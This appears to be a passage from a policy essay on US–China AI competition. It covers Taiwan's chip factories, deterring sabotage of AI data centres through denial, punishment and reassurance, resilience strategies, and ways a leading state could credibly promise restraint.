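Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so an AI rivalry could give China a second reason to act in its existing dispute over the island. Hendrycks and colleagues consider America's dependence on Taiwanese factories a strategic weakness and want the United States to make more AI chips at home.

Suppose China's leaders value control of Taiwan at 10 and put the harm they would suffer from a blockade, in lost trade, lives and the risk of a wider war, at 15. They would not blockade the island. If the blockade would also delay an American AI takeoff, and they valued that delay at another 10, it would become worthwhile, although neither reason would be enough alone. A blockade would also be easier to defend politically than missile strikes on data centres in Virginia, since China could present it as an internal matter.

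Hendrycks and Khoja say powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But a blockade would not disable the chips American companies already own. In 2025 the United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China. Even if the United States could add no new chips and China doubled its computing power every year, China would need more than two years to catch up. So a blockade might help China in a long race but would do little to stop a takeoff that was only months away.

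The threat to Taiwan may be greatest before an AI takeoff looks close, while China still has time to benefit from an attack. A near-tie in AI models could encourage China to blockade Taiwan if it believed that chips were the main thing keeping the United States ahead. But a blockade would cut off any advanced chips China still gets from Taiwan, which should make it more cautious.

More chip factories in the United States would reduce what China could gain from blockading Taiwan. They might also lead China to doubt that the United States would fight for Taiwan once it no longer needed the island's chips. That doubt could make an invasion more tempting, although the United States had security commitments in the region long before AI mattered.

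Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that in a war over Taiwan, either country might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its rival or force it to back down, even if AI had nothing to do with how the war started. A government afraid to sabotage its rival's laboratories in peacetime might feel much freer to do so once the two armies were fighting.

China would be less likely to start such a war if it could not expect a quick victory. In the same collection, Fearon suggests protecting American and allied missiles in the region the way countries protect nuclear weapons. Improved targeting could make this harder, so America and its allies would need either time to prepare or similar AI of their own, which they should have in a near-tie.

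### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways a country can discourage an attack on its AI programme. It can make the attack likely to fail (denial), make the consequences for the attacker too severe (punishment) or make peace more attractive (reassurance).

Denial includes guarding data centres, hiding them, building spare ones and improving defences against hackers. It does not require the rival to believe any threat or promise. But a country has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker can target whatever the country has left unprotected, including its researchers. A cyberattack may cost so little that a government will try it even with a small chance of success.

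Threatening punishment costs less until a country has to carry it out. Making the threat believable is hard, especially if the attack was small or nobody can prove who was behind it. The threat's effect also depends on what each side stands to lose. A country that is losing the AI race might willingly sacrifice its own data centres to destroy its rival's better ones, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. In a near-tie the losses would be more even, so the threat of retaliation in kind should work better. However, the United States still has much more computing power, and so more to lose.

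The two countries could reassure each other by sharing technology, letting each other inspect their projects or deliberately leaving some of their own data centres vulnerable. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well. But old suspicions fade slowly, so Chinese leaders will notice any American action that confirms what they already believe.

A government can combine the three approaches, but it cannot protect its data centres as well as possible while leaving them vulnerable to reassure a rival. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) choose protection. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter new AI-based weapons quickly, so that it can survive the transition to AGI whoever gets there first. The strategy draws on developments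 that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable, and it does not involve winning the race or slowing it down.

This conflicts with MAIM's advice to keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage. In Rideout's favour, a better-protected data centre does not threaten anyone by itself. But if the United States protected its projects and China could not, China would lose one of its few ways to stop an American monopoly, while its own projects remained exposed. Protection would do more for peace if both countries had it. Since Burdette and Demelash expect the country with a monopoly to be more likely to attack, the follower's resilience may matter even more than the leader's.

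Mazarr proposes something similar, called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI progress abroad, keep pace with that progress, and prepare American society for attacks and accidents involving AI. Mazarr thinks this would be enough because superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would give one country total dominance.

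A gradual shift is plausible for factories and hospitals, which take time to change, but less so for AI research and cyberattacks, where METR's measure of AI capability now doubles every 3.6 months. Mazarr accepts that governments expecting a sudden shift might still be tempted to attack, but sees little sign so far that either government thinks this way.

### Promises from the leader

A follower would have less reason to attack if it trusted the leader not to abuse its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could earn that trust. It calls the worst outcome "trampling," in which a country uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another's survival.

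The simplest step is a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, but it may not reassure a rival. Suppose a ruthless government could gain 1,000 by trampling its rival and would lose only 50 in reputation. It would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and then break it. A decent government would make the same promise, so the rival couldn't tell which kind it faced. The loss of reputation could be this small because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries would have few ways to punish a state that dominated them all.

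The paper therefore also considers "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make trampling difficult or impossible afterwards. These solve the problem more directly, but some depend on technology that does not exist yet. In the meantime, the United States could change who makes decisions about powerful AI, how officials may use it and who can authorise a war.

Such measures can help even if China still has serious doubts about American intentions. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that America would then trample China. If these chances are independent, the overall risk is 12.5%. If American restraint cuts the last chance to 20%, the overall risk falls to 5%, which might be low enough to prevent a war.

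In a near-tie, the leader also has to show restraint for less time. As *Demonstrating Restraint* notes, a country that expects to catch up needs to trust the leader only until it does. If China were eight months behind, it would have to trust America to hold back for about eight months, which is easier than believing in permanent goodwill. This helps less if a takeoff begins during those months, because America could then gain enough power to stop China from ever catching up.

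The two governments have at least begun to discuss AI. CNAS reports that Trump and Xi did so in Beijing in May and told officials to set up a channel for further talks. After another summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. If a data centre failed for no obvious reason, either government could use the incident channel to ask the other what it knew before deciding whether to retaliate.
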